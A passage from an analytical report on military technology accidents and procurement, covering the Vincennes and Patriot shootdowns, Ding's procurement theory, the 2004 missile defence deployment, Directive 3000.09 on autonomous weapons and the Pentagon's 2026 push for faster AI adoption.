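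A better display might not have changed the outcome. Crowe thought the altitude reports were unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. The captain was also in the middle of a fight, with an unidentified aircraft flying straight at him from a military airfield. But Crowe was not a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had first told the public the airliner was diving, flying faster than 500 miles per hour, and outside its normal corridor. Within seven weeks, the ship's recordings showed that all three statements were wrong.

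Nobody in the Navy faced discipline over the shootdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, although the Pentagon promised to modify the displays. The Navy kept Aegis in service. The military acted much more forcefully when its own pilots were dying than when the victims were foreign civilians, although comparing a single ship's mistake with a repeated fault in Patriot is risky.

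### Ding's theory: accidents begin in procurement

In 1988 Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings blamed the Vincennes's sailors rather than Aegis. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that blaming the sailors leaves out the people who bought and designed the software. The official report mentions the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA, the main contractor for Aegis. Ding's *Machine Failing* argues that many military software accidents begin years before anyone uses the system. Normal accidents theory and high reliability theory, by contrast, mostly study how organisations run a system once it is in use.

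The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method. It follows the same fixed order as the standard acquisition route, from specifications to testing to fielding. Users have little say until the testing stage, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the Aegis software specification and then met the developers once, for a few hours. Ding thinks that this method causes accidents in three ways:

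- **It produces confusing controls.** Hawley told him that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.
- **It leaves dangers undiscovered.** Developers who rarely meet users do not find out how they will really operate the system, as with the batteries that ran for 100 hours.
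- **It leaves known dangers in place.** By the time users complain, nobody wants to pay for a new design. Patriot's trouble in telling friends from enemies is Ding's main example.

He tests the theory on the Vincennes, the Patriot fratricides, a collision at sea and an airlift. The collision killed ten sailors on 21 August 2017, when the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore. Its commander had switched the touch-screen steering system to a backup mode that let several stations take control, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. Federal accident investigators concluded that the design had made such errors more likely. The designers had not consulted the Navy's own experts on how people use machines, and sailors had regularly turned off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. When the Navy eventually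 asked its crews, they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls.

The Kabul airlift is the one success among Ding's cases. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The Air Force scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, which releases early versions and improves them with users. The software began to fail because the evacuation needed more flights than it could handle. Kessel Run's engineers fixed it within 12 hours while talking to its users. Kessel Run had replaced a programme that Lockheed Martin won in 2006, which still had little contact with users ten years after officials set its requirements.

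### How well the theory holds up

Ding looks for evidence that would separate his theory from its rivals. Procurement is the best explanation for a flaw that was known or predictable, had not made the system more complex, and could not have been overcome by better training. The missing altitude indicator comes close to meeting these conditions, because an engineer asked for it more than ten years before the shootdown, and adding it would have made Aegis simpler to use.

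Normal accidents theory explains the F/A-18 shootdown better. That accident required a false track from several radars, an improvised standby rule and an ambiguous order, a combination nobody had planned for. A similar coincidence may have occurred aboard the Vincennes. By one account, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending, because the number now referred to the American plane. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the danger of changing the numbers without alerting anyone.

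High reliability theory, which emphasises skill and training, is a more serious rival explanation. Ding argues that even experienced Patriot crews would have had too little time to overrule the computer. The Ministry of Defence's finding weakens that argument, since a crew trained to wait might have seen the Tornado reclassified. Training and management also failed on the McCain, whose crew was exhausted and did not know its steering system well. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, which is not a neutral source, reports that in 1988 sailors on the nearby USS Sides correctly judged the airliner harmless seconds before the Vincennes fired.

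Hawley, Ding's most important source on Patriot, draws on all three theories. He blames what he calls the "irreversible waterfall", but he also considers mistakes like those of 2003 "normal accidents" and wishes that Patriot units behaved more like high reliability organisations. The three explanations can all be true, because bad procurement can produce a system so complicated that accidents become likely and training cannot keep up.

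Ding's choice of cases is a bigger problem. The Pentagon has bought most of its software by the waterfall method, so almost any accident will involve a system developed that way. He doesn't study any waterfall systems that worked safely for decades, or any quickly updated systems that killed someone. The Kabul mission was also a less demanding test of safety, because an error there might have left an aircraft without tanker fuel and forced it to land in the wrong country. Ding acknowledges this and notes that one mission does not prove much. His evidence shows that procurement contributed to these accidents, but not how much safer the alternative is.

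### Speed and recklessness

If Ding is even partly right, a slow, formal process can be less safe than quick development with users. This complicates both sides' arguments about military AI. People who expect militaries to be careful often cite their long procurement timetables, while people who fear a race treat every shortened timetable as a danger sign. The Army first developed the idea for Patriot in 1961, according to CSIS's *Patriot*, and fielded it 23 years later. Even after that long development, crews did not have an accurate picture of what the system could do.

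Other military systems had problems like Patriot's. In another review of military software, the General Accounting Office found that the Pentagon often defined its requirements badly and sometimes failed to test whole systems together. An upgrade to the Cheyenne Mountain warning centre had much the same problems and was on track to be delivered eight years late.

Dhahran also shows the dangers of quick development. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, a pace that would suit an AI company, and one of the changes turned a harmless rounding error into a fatal one. The programmers had good reason to hurry, because without changes the system could not have coped with ballistic missiles. But nobody tested the altered software by running it for 100 hours, and the Army carried out an endurance test only after the war.

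A fast process is therefore safer than a slow one only if users can tell the developers what is going wrong and someone repeats the important tests after each change. AI companies are good at learning from users, since they hear from millions of customers and can update a model within days. OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 put the repeated testing at risk. A military that copied the companies' pace without their contact with users could end up with the faults of both systems.

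Learning from users also means that some faults will first appear in use. That is tolerable in flight-scheduling software, but a fault in a missile system may kill an aircrew the first time it appears. Ding himself doubts that constant updating suits nuclear command and control. For weapons, the early users would have to be soldiers in realistic trials, with the power to send a design back.

The Pentagon says it wants to work this way, but the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre, found that the Pentagon's use of such methods falls far short of its enthusiasm for them. Established contractors make good money from waterfall contracts and know how to win them, and programme offices have little room in their schedules and budgets for a redesign.

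## Missile defense in 2004: deployment before testing was complete

In the second half of 2004 the United States began installing interceptors against long-range missiles, although nobody had yet fired that type of interceptor at a target. The independent test office had reported its doubts about the programme and made dozens of recommendations, but the president went ahead with deployment.

### Hitting a warhead in space

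The Pentagon built the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system to stop a small number of missiles from a country such as North Korea. After a long-range missile's engines burn out, its warhead coasts through space. Radars track it during this "midcourse" phase, and a rocket launches from a silo in Alaska or California. The rocket releases a "kill vehicle", a small craft with its own sensors and thrusters, which steers into the warhead and destroys it by the force of the collision.

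Decoys make interception much harder. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. Safeguard, the 1970s system, had a second layer of short-range missiles that fired after the atmosphere had separated the decoys from the warheads, according to a history by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2022), which campaigns for missile defense. Safeguard's interceptors also carried nuclear warheads, so they did not need a direct hit. GMD has no such second layer, and its interceptors must hit the warhead directly.

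A realistic test would send a target past the real radars from a plausible direction, with decoys an enemy might use, at a time the crew did not expect. In 2004 the Pentagon could not run such a test. The independent test office's *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)* (2004) explains that the existing radars were in the wrong places for the Pacific test range, and that safety rules limited what testers could fly there. In the next planned test, testers would use the target's own GPS readings in place of tracking by a radar in Alaska. The Missile Defense Agency, which ran the programme, was adding five new areas for intercepts, but GAO's *Missile Defense* (February 2004) found that it would have tested only one of them by September.

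### How the programme left the normal route

In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea, Iran and Iraq could develop missiles able to reach the United States with little warning. Weeks later, North Korea launched a missile over Japan. Congress responded by making it national policy to deploy an "effective" defence "as soon as is technologically possible," in a law President Clinton signed in 1999.

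GAO reports that in August 2000 the independent test office made 50 recommendations and advised that the test results supported further development but not deployment. The next month, Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor.

George W. Bush took office in 2001 and made Rumsfeld his Secretary of Defense. That December, Bush announced that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defences. On 2 January 2002 Rumsfeld signed a memo that created the Missile Defense Agency and took its work off the standard acquisition route:

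- It cancelled the existing requirements documents, which set out what each weapon had to do, and exempted the programme from the process that produces them.
- It kept each part of the system out of the formal acquisition process until one of the services took over buying it.
- It let the Secretary decide whether to use test equipment for real defence in an emergency.

Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002) reported that the Missile Defense Agency no longer had to report on costs and schedules in the usual way, and that the independent test office would not oversee many of its tests. POGO objected in *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* that the test office had not received full access to the agency's test documents.

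Cancelling the requirements mattered most. Officials could reject the Sergeant York partly because the Army had written down in advance how well it should perform. GMD had no such standard, so almost any result could count as progress. Rumsfeld could cancel the requirements with a memo because the process that set them was department policy, the kind of rule that Hegseth wanted more of in 2026.

On 16 December 2002 Bush ordered deployment to begin in 2004, in the directive *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002). He announced the decision the next day, six days after an interceptor had missed its target. The plan was to install ten interceptors in 2004 and ten more in 2005.

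The law still required a report from the independent test office before full-rate production. The Pentagon told GAO that no law required operational testing of items still in development, and that it would run such tests before full-rate production. In *What are the Prospects, What are the Costs?*, a critic testifying to Congress accused the agency of getting around the law by calling the interceptors "fielded" rather than "deployed" and "test assets". The labels helped the agency because it would not reach the legal deadline for testing the interceptors as long as they counted as development items.

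### Twelve hits in twenty attempts

| Period | Intercept attempts | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to February 2005 | 2 | 0 |
| 2006 to 2008 | 3 | 3 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014 to 2023 | 4 | 4 |

The first eight attempts used a substitute booster rocket. Just before deployment, GAO's *Missile Defense* (April 2004) noted that no part of the system had flown in the form the Pentagon was about to field, and that GMD had never undergone an unscripted test. The five hits therefore showed that a kill vehicle could find and strike a warhead when engineers had arranged the encounter, an achievement many physicists had doubted was possible. But the hits were little evidence of how the system would perform in a surprise attack.

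The agency installed six interceptors in Alaska between July and November 2004 and planned to put two in California by the end of December. In mid-December it tried for the first time to launch an interceptor with the fielded hardware and software, but the rocket shut down before leaving the ground. The office had said beforehand that a hit was not an objective of this test, so some counts leave it out. In a second attempt in February 2005, the interceptor also failed to leave its silo. According to Mostly Missile Defense's *GMD Flight Tests of Operationally-Configured Interceptors* (2012), the deployed type of interceptor first flew in December 2005, more than a year after the first one was installed.

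The system's later record is better but uneven. It missed three times in a row between 2010 and 2013 and has hit its target in every attempt since, including a 2019 test in which two interceptors flew at one intercontinental missile. American Machinist (2023) called the December 2023 hit the programme's 13th intercept, presumably counting both interceptors from the 2019 test.

The Missile Defense Agency has advertised a hit rate of 82 percent (92 of 112 attempts), but that figure combines GMD, whose own rate is 60 percent, with three systems that mostly defend against shorter-range missiles.

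### What the independent test office concluded

At the end of 2004 the office judged that "some limited defensive capability likely exists" against a North Korean missile, but said it had too little test data to describe the system's capabilities with confidence. In a companion report, *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* (2004), it explained that any estimate would have to rely heavily on computer simulations. Engineers needed flight tests to check some of those simulations, but the agency had postponed those tests. The office had agreed to each postponement because ground tests kept revealing faults that the agency needed to fix first.

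In April 2004, GAO expected the system's effectiveness to be "largely unproven" when the system went on alert. In March 2005, it called the system's performance "uncertain and unverified".

In a later annual report, quoted by the blog Alert 5, the office still found only a limited capability against small numbers of simple missiles and described the interceptors' reliability as low. In its most recent assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)* (2026), the office was more favourable, finding that GMD has now demonstrated it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided all its sensors are working. But the office rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because it lacked resources for future flight tests, and GMD's only listed flight test in fiscal 2025 ended in a simulated intercept. More than twenty years after the first interceptors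 were installed, the office still wants more realistic targets.

### The case for fielding an imperfect defence

Rumsfeld gave the best-known defence of the decision at a press briefing on the day of the announcement. He said the United States had no way to stop a long-range missile, so a limited system would be "better than nothing" (Department of Defense, *Defense Department Briefing Transcript*, 2002).

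Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose each of the first eight interceptors had only a 20 percent chance of hitting, independent of the others. If the crew fired all eight at a single missile, they would stop it 83 percent of the time. That is worth a great deal of money when the missile might carry a nuclear weapon. However, eight interceptors of the same untested design could easily share the kind of fault that engineers find by testing, and then firing all eight would be no better than firing one.

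His second argument was that the Pentagon would learn from deploying the system. He compared it to the Predator drone, which American forces were using in Afghanistan before it had finished its tests. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the agency's director, told senators in 2003 that testing already gave enough confidence to take the first steps (*The Warfighting Community Has Been Heavily Involved From The Beginning*). The argument about learning had some merit, because soldiers learned to operate the equipment and the new silos, radars and control centres also formed a test range, which the independent test office expected to make later tests more realistic.

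The Predator is a poor comparison for GMD because its crews flew it constantly and found out what went wrong, as users of a commercial AI model do. By keeping interceptors in silos, the agency could learn how well they survived storage. It had to launch them to learn whether they could hit a target, and it could have done that without declaring the system operational. GMD has never faced a real attack, so its users have had no chance to find faults in combat.

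Rumsfeld also expected some deterrence, but only as much as the system's real capability justified, because other countries would understand what it could do. He was more candid than many of the programme's critics acknowledged. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), an advocacy group, asserted that the system "will be ineffective against a real attack". The test record could not support that claim either, but it did support the group's narrower points that nobody had demonstrated a defence and that Congress should require realistic tests before deployment.

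### What the early start cost

The deadline affected the budget almost at once. Between February 2003 and February 2004, the estimated cost of the first stage rose from $6.24 billion to $7.36 billion, even though the agency cut the planned number of ship-based interceptors from 20 to 9. GAO also found that the agency's reports to Congress left out the long-term costs of buying and running the system, because the Pentagon classed the whole programme as research.

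The agency later repeated the approach with a newer kill vehicle, at greater cost. It installed interceptors carrying the new model before any had hit a target, and both tests of it in 2010 failed. Engineers traced the second failure to vibration that upset the guidance system. By 2012 GAO put the cost of proving the new model in flight tests at about $1 billion, up from $236 million, and the interceptors already in their silos needed refitting. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds DoD Report Offers Limited Insight Into GMD Testing Options* (2014) reported that, as of April 2014, the corrected model had not yet intercepted a target. The first hit came that June.

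Unreliable interceptors also protect against fewer missiles. The War Zone's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked* reports that the military planned to fire at least two interceptors at each missile because of the kill vehicle's mixed record. The 44 interceptors the United States had in place by late 2017 could therefore engage at most 22 missiles.

The agency then tried to replace the kill vehicle but cancelled the replacement in 2019, after its cost had more than tripled. According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*, experts inside and outside the programme had warned about its technical problems, and managers had not dealt with them adequately. GAO found in 2024 that the plan for the next interceptor again overlaps design with production (*GAO Says NGI Plan With Overlapping Design And Production Adds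 Risk*).

The 2002 decision cannot explain all of this, since kill vehicles are hard to build and the cancelled replacement failed under different leaders. But the refitting was a direct result of installing interceptors before testing them. Military programmes outside missile defense also go ahead before their technology is ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes that entered the middle tier of acquisition between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology.

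### North Korea or the president's promise?

Officials genuinely feared North Korea. Bush's directive names the country, Rumsfeld had studied its missiles for years, and the first interceptors were meant to stop an attack from Northeast Asia. At the December 2002 briefing, a reporter cited warnings that North Korean missiles might reach the West Coast by 2004. North Korea did not successfully test an intercontinental missile until 2017, but officials could not have known that in 2002.

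The threat explains why the United States wanted a defence, but it does not explain the timing of the deployment very well. Clinton had faced much the same threat and waited. By 2002 the treaty no longer prevented deployment, and the interceptor had hit its target in four of the five tests since Clinton's decision. But the independent test office's main objection, the lack of realistic tests, still applied. The biggest change was the new administration. Bush presented the deployment as part of a commitment he had made when he became president, and RFE/RL (2002) noted that he traced his resolve to his first day in office, months before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

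Critics suspected that Bush wanted a success before the 2004 election. Rumsfeld denied this, telling reporters that the decision was "driven by acute rationality." The target date of 30 September fell about five weeks before the vote, but it was also the last day of the government's fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense* dates the initial capability to the end of 2004, after the election. The evidence fits a long-standing political commitment better than a campaign stunt.

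Neither explanation resembles the race between AI companies. The United States feared an enemy's missiles, but it was not racing another country to field a missile defence, and a rival's defence would not have made the American one worthless. Two more years of testing would have done harm only if North Korea had been able to attack in that time and had chosen to.

Weinberger could act on the independent test office's bad report about the Sergeant York because the gun was the Army's project and he had little to lose by canceling it. GMD was the president's own policy, and the Secretary who received the office's findings had spent years arguing for missile defense. Congress could have withheld the money until the system passed a realistic test, but it generally supported the president's approach.

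## Autonomous weapons that militaries chose not to use

President Bush fielded missile defense before its tests were complete, but militaries have also held back from using weapons that gave machines a larger role in combat. The US Navy withdrew one such weapon, the Air Force cancelled another, and the Army sent a third to a war, where it reportedly never fired. These cases are among the best evidence that commanders are wary of autonomy, although distrust explains only part of each outcome.

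### The argument from reliability

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office revised the policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, thinks that armed forces have strong reasons of their own to be careful. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries." Soldiers' lives depend on reliable weapons. Commanders are also legally responsible for the force they use, whatever the weapon, so an officer may be blamed if a machine picks the wrong target.

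Horowitz therefore expects officers to wait until an autonomous weapon is at least as good as what they already have. In the race model's terms, he thinks *k* is close to zero, because a military gains almost nothing by skimping on reliability.

The M16 and the safety of foreign civilians are both problems for this argument. Horowitz relies on the law of war to protect those civilians. When Schneider asked what would happen if leaders ignored the law, Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons.

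### Tomahawk, LOCAAS and SWORDS

In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile for sinking Soviet ships. It could fly about 250 nautical miles, which took around half an hour. A warship moving at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in that time, so the missile flew a search pattern and attacked the ship it found. The Navy never fired it in combat and withdrew it in the early 1990s.

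Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer, told Paul Scharre for the book *Army of None* (2018) that officers had been reluctant to launch the anti-ship Tomahawk at a distant target they could not be sure of. Horowitz's argument predicts this kind of distrust. But the Soviet navy was also ceasing to be a threat, and the Navy had more use for Tomahawks that hit targets on land. After China built a large fleet, the Navy bought long-range anti-ship missiles again, including one, the LRASM, that can find its target with its own sensors. Better technology helped, but the Navy's interest faded and returned with the need to attack ships at long range, which suggests that this need mattered more than distrust.

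The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small jet-powered munition that Lockheed Martin developed for the Air Force. It was designed to loiter over an area, recognise vehicles such as tanks by their shape, and attack them. The Air Force dropped it in the 2000s without fielding it. Doubts about its reliability would have been reasonable, since a tank is much harder to pick out than a ship at sea. But the Air Force had other new weapons to pay for, and American forces were by then fighting insurgents who had no tanks. LOCAAS is the weakest evidence of distrust among the three cases, because no commander had the chance to refuse it in a war.

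SWORDS was a tracked robot with a machine gun. A soldier drove it, aimed the gun and fired by remote control, so it was not autonomous. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. The next year Popular Mechanics reported an Army official, Kevin Fahey, as saying that the gun had moved when nobody intended it to. The story spread that the Army had pulled the robots out for this reason. The magazine later corrected the story, explaining that the movements had happened in tests before the deployment and that the robots were still in Iraq.

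Fahey also warned that one really bad accident could set armed robots back by 10 or 20 years. Of the three cases, SWORDS is the best evidence of distrust, because soldiers had the weapon in a war and still did not fire it. But there were only three robots, so soldiers may have had few occasions to use them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In 2012 the Pentagon made its caution official policy in Directive 3000.09, which Scharre helped to draft. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. People often describe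 it as requiring a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, which Horowitz (2025) calls a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Under the directive's definition, an autonomous weapon can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

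Under the 2023 revision, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile sent against one known formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while LOCAAS, searching for any tank in an area, would have been autonomous. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) considers this the revision's most important clarification.

Unless exempt, autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

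| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a ship the operator chose | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A munition that searches an area for any tank | Yes |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No |
| A supervised gun that defends an uncrewed ship | No, since 2023 |
| A supervised gun that selects people as targets | Yes |
| A jammer that chooses which enemy radar to disrupt | No, because it is non-lethal |
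| A separate program that recommends targets to a commander | Probably not, because it may not count as a weapon |

The exemption for defensive weapons covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, but a crewed aircraft counts as equipment. A new weapon like Patriot could therefore avoid the senior review, despite the shootdowns of 2003.

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, even if the Pentagon buys it through a rapid acquisition pathway. Testers must account for an enemy that adapts and look for unexpected behaviour. After later changes to the weapon, they must check that critical safety features still work, which might have caught Patriot's clock error.

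Weapons that need senior review must meet further conditions before a military can field them. Engineers must show that they can reprogramme the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls easily. The reviewers also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or use that could make it fail.

Scharre points out that the revision softened one part of the testing rule. In 2012 the tests had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, but since 2023 they have had to provide "sufficient confidence". The revision also clarifies that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. This is realistic, because no weapon is perfectly reliable, but it leaves officials to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

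### A review that may never have stopped anything

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required a waiver request to come from three officials, and the waiver could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of four officials has been able to request a waiver, and the directive no longer excludes the legal review from it, although it still cites separate Pentagon rules on such reviews. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing.

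Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, according to a summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

It is unclear whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Horowitz confirmed, before the 2023 revision, that nobody had triggered the full process. Later in 2023 the Pentagon would not say whether it was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Bajak's (2023) *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

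The review could have gone unused because officers were too cautious to propose weapons that needed one. But they could also have designed weapons to fit the exemptions, or obtained waivers. Gaps in procedure may also explain part of this. Scharre notes that the 2012 version did not tell officials where to start the process, and that the Pentagon's buying procedures did not require them to ask whether a weapon needed review. The 2023 revision fixed both problems.

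### The directive in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. The deadline was 3 September, but in early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

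Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon AI memo from January "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. This probably overstates the memo's legal effect, since the Arms Control Association still described the requirement as part of the directive in its July/August issue. However, the requirement is department policy, so the Pentagon can remove it.

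Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, warned Hegseth that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy could trick a badly tested weapon into harming people in an allied country, hoping that country would then close its bases to American forces. This risk gives commanders a selfish reason to protect at least some foreign civilians.

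Congress could write much of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement and create a record of failures and near misses. The bill would also require the independent test office to ensure that autonomous weapons work against enemies that adapt. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, so the office could have more duties and far fewer people. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include such protections in the year's defence bill.

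### Autonomous weapons that militaries did use

By Horowitz's own count, about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, so we can't conclude that militaries dislike autonomy from three weapons that the United States hardly used. One of the fielded weapons is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. If too many missiles are approaching for the crew to handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks targets and fires. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes for similar reasons.

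Militaries accepted autonomy in weapons such as Patriot because people were too slow to do the job, and Patriot's record shows that they did not always wait until the autonomy worked well. The American cases are better evidence that militaries were reluctant to let a machine search a wide area for targets, or to put a gun on a robot, when commanders had other ways to do the job.

That reluctance can disappear quickly, because under Horowitz's standard militaries judge a new weapon against the existing ones. Suppose a drone hits its target on 70 percent of flights when a pilot steers it by radio, but only 40 percent when it finds the target by itself. A sensible commander would use the piloted drone. If the enemy jams the radio on two flights out of three, the piloted drone succeeds only about 23 percent of the time. The autonomous drone is now the better weapon, although it has not improved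 and attacks the wrong things as often as before.

Something similar happened in Ukraine, where heavy jamming led engineers to build drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. The reliability argument therefore predicts caution in peacetime better than it predicts caution in a war that a military might lose.

### Software that recommends targets

Even a military that is careful with autonomous weapons may be less careful with software that helps officers choose targets. The directive applies only to weapons. It does cover a weapon that finds and ranks possible targets for its own operator, so it is unclear whether it also covers a separate program that recommends targets for a whole force.

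The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said this would be a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the process from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

Horowitz worries more about software like the Maven Smart System than about a rogue drone swarm. Maven is a dashboard that combines intelligence for commanders and may suggest increasingly specific courses of action. The main danger is automation bias. In the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he describes an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time but that its users treat as 90 or 95 percent accurate. Those users would expect 50 to 100 mistakes in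 1,000 recommendations, but there would be 200.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found in an earlier study that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. People who knew nothing tended to avoid it, and people who knew more judged it more accurately. This is a reason to worry about senior leaders, who may know a little about AI but not have the training and standard procedures that apply to soldiers in the field.

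There is also less pressure to make this software reliable than to make a weapon reliable. People nearby notice when a robot's gun swings the wrong way, but a wrong address on a target list looks just like a correct one, and the officer who approves it may never learn who was in the building.

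## The Pentagon's push for faster AI adoption, 2025–2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), in which he told officials to copy the way AI companies compete. The pressures behind the M16 and the Sergeant York only resembled commercial ones, but people who expect militaries to repeat the companies' mistakes can now cite an official policy. It is less clear how far the Pentagon has followed the policy.

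### What the January memo ordered

Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins." He told officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment." AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what its developers intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may have used it more loosely, for example to mean how well a system suits its job.

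He also set a target of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and required the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers that would make this possible. Meeting the target became a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that needs longer could lose a contract. The target does not stop officials from holding back a model that fails a test, but it leaves them little time for testing.

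Another passage lists "blockers" for officials to eliminate, including contracting, hiring, security approvals, and "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing is one of the obstacles. A more generous reading is that officials should remove whatever gets in the way of testing. Officials are also told to weigh risks "as if we were at war."

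Seven "pace-setting projects" would show the rest of the Pentagon how to work this way. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents that help commanders with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. GenAI.mil gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to leading commercial models. Each project has a single leader and must show progress every month. Users were due to give the first demonstrations within six months.

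### Commercial competition as official policy

Hegseth wrote that competition between small teams "is the engine of commercial AI leadership" and added, "We must bring this model into the Department." The AI office would measure how much people used each AI system and how much it helped their missions. Each system's continued funding would depend mainly on those figures. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could also lose funding.

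These rules give Pentagon managers some of the same incentives that managers at an AI company have. The memo calls for metrics on speed, use and mission impact, but not on how often a system is wrong. Suppose two teams build rival programs for planning supply convoys. One releases its program in March, while the other spends the month looking for faults. By April the first team has users and a better score for speed. The second team gets credit for its caution only if the first team's faults do enough damage to show up in the figures for mission impact.

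Hegseth also copied a commercial practice that can make software safer. He wanted developers to give AI to its users and get their feedback "within days not years." Jeffrey Ding recommends a similar approach. But the memo does not require anyone to repeat important tests after each update, which the Army failed to do with Patriot's clock.

Commercial success may also be a poor guide to how AI performs in combat, as Lindsay (2023) had already warned in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. War is rare and unpredictable, and it lacks the rule of law under which AI companies operate. A program could top the usage rankings because it writes good emails, without anyone finding out what it does when an enemy feeds it false data.

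In one respect, the memo doesn't fit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which a team with a bigger lead chooses more safety. Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries and must build on that lead, yet he asked officials to accept more risk. He may think the lead could vanish quickly. Or the pressure may come less from China than from the AI companies, whose models change so often that any slower buyer looks out of date. Hegseth called the race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation."

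### What the new board can waive

The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive only non-statutory requirements. The law that Congress passed after the early troubles of the M16 and the Sergeant York therefore still binds the Pentagon, but several of the safeguards that matter for AI are not in that law.

| Safeguard | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
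| The independent test office approves operational test plans for major programmes | Law | No |
| The office reports on a major weapon before full-rate production | Law | No |
| Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09, a department policy | Possibly, though the directive has its own waiver procedure |
| AI projects follow the Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets | A 2021 memo | It hardly needs to, because the tenets are not binding rules |

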